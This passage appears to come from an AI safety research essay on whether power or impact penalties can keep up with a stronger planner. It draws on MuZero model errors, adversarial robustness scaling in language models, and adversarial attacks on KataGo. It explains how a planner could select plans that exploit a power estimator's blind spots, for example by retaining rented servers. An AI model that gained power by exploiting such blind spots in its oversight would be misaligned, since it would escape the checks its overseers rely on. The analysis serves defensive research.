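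Approximation may not explain the whole difference. The agents with learned values used a shorter horizon (γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99), and in the environment with two boxes they trained for a tenth as many episodes. The estimator was also small, with one hidden layer of 30 units, although Krakovna and colleagues chose that size after trying up to three layers and up to 200 units. They also kept the agent's planning ability the same.

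The review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) called the early results with such penalties promising but found that important challenges remained. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced AUP's Q-functions with scores from other evaluators, including language models, and adjusted the penalty's weight according to the harm observed after each action. Adjusting the weight this way works only if someone notices the harm, and a gain in power that the estimator missed might cause no visible harm until much later.

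### What MuZero's model learns

The agents in both sets of experiments learned attainable utilities directly, without a world model. The argument that a capable planner will also foresee its own gains in power assumes that the planner and the penalty share a world model. Nobody seems to have tested this argument with a power penalty, but research on MuZero shows where a planner's model tends to be accurate.

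MuZero is a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. It uses a learned model of the game to search through possible actions, and a policy network directs the search towards actions that look promising. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout.

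They first ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to take it. On all three tasks, the model predicted the rewards of unlikely sequences less accurately than those of likely ones. This pattern seemed clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became more predictable.

They then used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. Early models made large errors on later policies in the pole and spacecraft tasks. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the predictions covered five steps instead of ten.

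These results partly support the optimistic view, since the model did become accurate about new kinds of plans as the policy shifted toward them, but only after a delay. A planner looking for improvements needs accurate predictions about plans the agent hasn't tried, and the model was accurate about plans similar to earlier ones.

To see how the planner used the model, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all actions alike. On the pole task, this unguided search did much worse with the learned model than with an exact one. On the other two tasks, it failed completely with the learned model. In Breakout, removing the guidance hurt the search at least as much with an exact model, so errors in the learned model may not explain that failure.

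Planning guided by the policy network improved on the network's own choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but much less than planning with an exact model did. On the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the guidance kept the search among action sequences that the model predicted more accurately. The guidance therefore worked much like a KL limit, making the planner less vulnerable to its model's errors but also less able to find new plans.

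### Why sharing a model may not be enough

MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and the agent's own choices. A model trained this way could predict that plan C is worth 9 for the task without representing the agent's control of the data centre, since nothing in its training requires that. For the penalty to benefit from a shared model, designers would also have to train the model to predict whatever matters for the auxiliary rewards.

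A broader model could still systematically underestimate power. Doing nothing usually leaves the agent in a familiar situation, where the model is fairly accurate about the best policies for the auxiliary rewards. A novel plan might put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where the best policies are also unfamiliar. If the model underestimates those policies, the agent will underestimate its attainable utility after the plan but not after doing nothing, so the penalty will be too low. He et al. didn't study auxiliary rewards, but their results for early models and later policies show the kind of error that would cause this.

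Sharing a model does protect against some mistakes. Suppose a planner compares plan A, which scores 4, with 100 plans that each have a task value of 9 and a true penalty of 8. The shared model describes 80 of these plans correctly, and each of them scores 1. It overlooks one fact about each of the remaining 20:

| What the overlooked fact affects | Plans | Predicted task value | Estimated penalty | Proxy score |
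|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the agent's power | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the agent's power | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

In the first ten plans, the same mistake hides both the power and the benefit to the task, so the planner has no reason to choose them. But it will always choose one of the other ten. Such a plan might rent servers for a job, and the model might wrongly predict that the agent will lose access when the job ends. The job goes as predicted, so the mistake doesn't reduce the plan's apparent value.

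The agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, and it can't tell that the plan is a mistake. If it checks the plan again with the same model, it gets the same estimated penalty of 2, however much computation it uses. A second model might give a different estimate and reveal the problem. This is the idea behind the pessimistic cost critics, but two models trained on the same experience may both leave out the same fact.

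If a better model reduced the second group from ten plans to one, the planner would choose the one that was left.

### Larger models under attack

Research on adversarial robustness studies how well models withstand an attacker that deliberately searches for inputs they get wrong. A planner similarly ends up with plans that an estimator gets wrong. The attacker is the harsher test because it only has to cause errors, while a planner's plan must also accomplish the task.

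Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. They measured how often an attack made a model misclassify an example it had classified correctly.

Larger models without special training were not reliably more robust. In classifying film reviews, one attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The smallest and largest models in that family both classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so accuracy on ordinary emails was a poor guide to robustness.

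Adversarial training, in which developers retrain a model on the inputs that fooled it, protected models much better than size alone. Howe and colleagues added 200 such inputs to the training data in each round. After five rounds, the attacks' success rate on several tasks fell from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, although each round took more computation. This trade-off would suit a power estimator, because adding computation is probably easier than finding out how much power a plan would really bring. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were also harder to exploit, but in both cases the improvement depended on suitable training data.

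The training protected models mainly against attacks like those they had trained on. Larger models also coped better with a somewhat different attack, but no model reliably withstood a very different one. Training against a strong attack protected models from a weaker one, but training against a weak attack gave larger models little protection from a strong one. If the same holds for power estimators, designers can't prepare an estimator for a strong planner by correcting the errors that a weak planner finds.

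Howe and colleagues also compared what attackers and defenders gain from extra computation. For a model of a given size, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore its old success rate with less than double its own computation. Attacks would therefore succeed more often if both sides increased their computation equally. For illustration, if the attacker's computation had to grow as the defender's to the power 0.8, a defender using 1,000 times as much could be matched by an attacker using only about 250 times as much.

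The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, although they didn't find a model large enough to show it. For power penalties, this suggests that training an estimator of fixed size for longer might not keep up with a planner whose computation grows at the same rate, but making the estimator larger might.

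### Go programs that train on their defeats

Go programs are a more demanding test of whether high average ability brings good worst-case performance. The strongest programs are far better than any human player, and each game has a clear winner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defended programs, most of them versions of the open-source program KataGo. For each one, they trained new opponents solely to beat it.

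The table shows how often these opponents won. It also shows how many search steps the defended program used for each move.

| Program | Search steps | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on positions from earlier attacks | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, against a different opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
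| KataGo after nine rounds of training against successive opponents | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against a different opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| A program with a different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against the opponents the program had trained against. In the nine-round experiment, each new version lost only a few per cent of its games against the previous opponent when it could search enough. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final program, won 81% of its games at 512 search steps. Tests against only the old opponents would have made the program look almost immune. Similarly, a designer who corrected a power estimator and then checked only the plans that had fooled it before could miss new plans that still fool it.

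Extra search often helped the defended program. The opponent that won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps won only 4% when it used 4,096. This supports the idea that an agent could correct some errors by using more computation to evaluate its plans. More search wasn't a complete solution, since another opponent still won 42% of its games against the same program at 65,536 steps.

The pattern had already appeared in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo's developer had trained the program until it was almost immune to one opponent, but after further training of its own, that opponent won 47% of 400 games. The paper suggested that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. The versions that Tseng and colleagues attacked had received more than twice as much adversarial training, and at the same number of search steps their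 new opponent won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. Doubling the training was therefore not enough, but the paper's suggestion may have referred to a larger increase.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed opponent took much less computation than training a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. The researchers suggest that a program might become fully robust if it could train against a large and varied enough collection of attacks, which would require ways to find attacks with less computation.

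A power estimator would face less pressure than these programs in one respect, because a planner has a task to complete and isn't trained purely to find the estimator's errors. But a Go program also receives the result of every game as feedback, which a power estimator lacks.

### When the estimator would keep pace

An estimator could keep pace with a stronger planner if it had at least the same knowledge, including knowledge that matters only for the auxiliary rewards. It would also have to search for good auxiliary policies about as thoroughly as the planner searches for good plans.

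Shared knowledge doesn't correct mistakes that the planner and estimator both make, so the estimator would also need training on plans that the planner selects. These plans should come from a planner at least as strong as the one the designers intend to deploy, since Howe and colleagues found that weak attacks were poor preparation for strong ones. Designers would need a simulator or another independent method to determine how much power each plan gives the agent, because carrying out the plan for real would give the agent that power. After each correction, they would need to run the search again to see which errors the planner finds next.

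How many corrections this takes depends on how many more kinds of blind spot a wider search finds. Suppose a planner comparing 10,000 plans is likely to find 20 kinds of blind spot in an estimator, and only a planner comparing a million plans is likely to find another 2,000 rarer kinds. If each correction fixes one kind, the estimator needs 20 corrections for the first planner and 2,020 for the second. To fix the rarer kinds with only 20 more corrections, each correction would have to fix about 100 kinds.

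The estimator would therefore have to generalize from each correction to many related errors. The larger language models did this to some extent when the new attack differed only somewhat from the old one. The Go programs mostly didn't. Nearly all the successful opponents used variations of one strategy, but programs that had learned to resist one variation still lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the variations about equally easy to defend against.
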